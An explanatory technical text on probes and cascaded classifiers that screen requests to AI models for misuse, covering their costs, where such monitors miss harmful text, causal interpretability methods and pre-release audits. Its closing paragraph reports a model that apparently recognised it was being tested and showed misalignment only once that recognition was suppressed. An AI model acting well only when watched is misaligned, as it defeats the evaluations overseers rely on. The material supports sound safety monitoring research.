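In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with separate classifiers in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained both to detect requests about biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts. A linear probe that took a moving average of the token scores performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier tested, which was 0.6% the size of the protected model.

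A copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. The copy uses the activations from all the earlier layers, and the original last layer still produces the response. Retraining as many as 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

The true computation figures are confidential, so the study gives illustrative ones, in which the probe uses 0.1% of the model's computation, the retrained layer 4.25% and the quarter-size classifier 25%. The retrained-layer method appends a question to each prompt, and processing that question adds a delay and presumably accounts for most of the 4.25%. The test data included prompts that people had written to defeat other classifiers, but nobody had tried to defeat the ones being tested, so their error rates could be higher in use.

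### Passing doubtful cases to a larger classifier

A service can combine a probe's low cost with a language model's accuracy by running the probe on every request and the larger classifier only on those the probe finds suspicious. If a share *f* of requests reaches the classifier, the average cost is

cost per request = probe + f × classifier.

Suppose the classifier uses 20% as much compute as answering the request, and 2% of requests reach it. The classifier then adds an average of 0.02 × 20% = 0.4% to the compute per request, a fiftieth of what classifying every request would add. The probe adds a negligible amount. The classifier delays only the requests that reach it.

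In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a two-stage system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of the two scores determined the result. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, or roughly one in 110 of those the probe passed on. Because the probe doesn't refuse requests by itself, it can be far more sensitive than would otherwise be acceptable.

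Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check all inputs and outputs and added 23.7%. If the 1% comes entirely from running the second classifier on 5.5% of traffic, that classifier adds about 18% to the computation for each request it checks, close to the 20% assumed above.

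The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system, but the 0.38% is an increase measured on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for an earlier-generation system on production traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third.

In Google's version, the probe decides cases that are clear either way and passes only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash, though an appendix gives the share as about 3%. The combination could also achieve lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the differences are within the margins of uncertainty.

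A harmful request that the probe scores as safe never reaches the larger classifier. If the probe sends 95% of harmful requests to the classifier and the classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%.

### What a probe costs on a busy server

A probe can slow a server more than its operation count suggests. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using a server running Beam, a model that uses about 23 billion parameters per token. Their probe has about 350,000 parameters, so it should add roughly 0.002% to the computation. But when it shared the model's four GPUs, the server produced 4.8% fewer tokens with 64 users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a separate GPU for the probe cut the loss to 0.6%, but reduced the average output per GPU by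 about 20%.

Part of the delay occurs because the server holds back each token until the probe has scored it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can also run a probe asynchronously, alongside text generation. This doesn't slow the response, but some harmful text may reach the user before the probe flags it.

Alfano and colleagues' probe updates a running summary of the conversation at every token. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%, but it still did better at equal false-alarm rates.

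For whole conversations, the gap was much smaller, at 94.1% to 92.6%. The probe's main advantage is therefore locating the harmful passage, which matters if the goal is to stop one step of an agent's work and let the rest continue. The comparison favours the probe because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models outperformed the probe at low false-alarm rates.

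### A probe, an estimate and an exact sweep

The next table compares the added computation per request for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on a 1,000-token prompt. The model's own forward pass takes 16 trillion operations and also serves as the clean run for patching.

| Added to each request | Operations | Compared with the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 8 million | 0.00005% |
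| Probe, with 2% of requests going to a 20% classifier | 64 billion | 0.4% |
| One AtP estimate for all heads | 48 trillion | 300% |
| Exact patching of every head | 16,400 trillion | 102,500% |

AtP needs a backward pass and another forward pass on the corrupted prompt. The exact sweep needs the corrupted run and 1,024 patched runs, although reusing activations from earlier layers would halve the computation. All these percentages are smaller for a long response, because generating it adds to the computation for the request itself.

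### Detecting a property and using it

A probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose an activation contains two numbers that are always equal in the training data, and later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second can be perfectly accurate, even though patching that number would not change the model's output. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as the difference between finding correlations and making causal claims.

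A probe can detect a concept without showing that the model's answer depends on it, but an intervention can test whether it does. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude models how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps redirected 54–70% of answers.

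A misuse filter doesn't need this causal evidence. If it reliably identifies harmful requests, it can block them whether or not the model uses the same signal. The evidence matters more when a developer wants to know why a model behaved badly, or whether removing a representation would change its behaviour.

### Does computation keep causal methods out of production?

The number of runs is enough to make exact causal sweeps of every request hard to use on live traffic. Researchers often give the same reason for causal methods in general, but for approximations it depends on several assumptions that don't all hold.

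A safety filter needs a decision on every request, but a service needs explanations only for the few requests where people will read them. If a company ran attribution patching (AtP) only on the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's system would refuse, it would add an average of 0.15% to the compute per request. Exact patching of all 1,024 heads for the same requests would add about 51%, or half that with reuse of earlier computation.

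Some approximations are fast enough for deployed models. AtP is practical for a small share of traffic, and AttriBoT and AT2 can find the passages behind a response in a fraction of the time it takes to generate the response. Software is a separate obstacle, since production servers normally discard the intermediate values that a backward pass needs.

AtP's errors are a stronger objection, because its estimates were good for some models and nearly useless for others, and operators of a live service can't assume that a new request is one of the good cases. Wulff and Cangelosi addressed this by running exact patching on the layers that AtP identified. Exactly patching the top 20 heads for each refused request would add another 1% to average computation, but would still miss any important head that AtP ranked too low.

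Finding a suitable contrast is probably the hardest part, because a user sends one prompt without a matching version that differs only in the detail of interest. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared prompts with and without a suggested answer and held the response fixed. Because the two prompts could differ in length, it matched tokens by their position in the response. This works when the researcher already knows which influence to test. On ordinary benchmark failures, the Microsoft team found a clean pair of output tokens in at most 41% of cases, even with human annotators. Deleting a passage avoids the problem, because the prompt without the passage is the contrast.

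More computing power would make exact patching practical on more requests, but it wouldn't provide the contrasting inputs that patching needs. It also wouldn't help companies that use a closed model through its provider. As *Rogue AI Agents* points out, these companies can see outputs, tool calls and logs but generally not activations, so they can't run even a linear probe.

### Audits before release

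Before release, a developer can choose the prompts, design the contrasts and spend hours on a single case. The computation is also easier to justify. Patching 1,024 heads on 1,000 prompts takes about a million forward passes, about 1% of the number needed to process one day's prompts for a service with 100 million requests a day.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include results from mechanistic interpretability. In its 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another on a given prompt. Anthropic (2026) also audited the model using a method that turns activations into written descriptions. Like a probe, this method reads information from the activations without testing whether the model uses it.

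Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one evaluation, possibly because it recognised that it was being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that subtracting a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to 8%. A probe could have detected the recognition, but an intervention was needed to show that changing it affected the model's behaviour. Some of the increase could still be a side effect of the subtraction.
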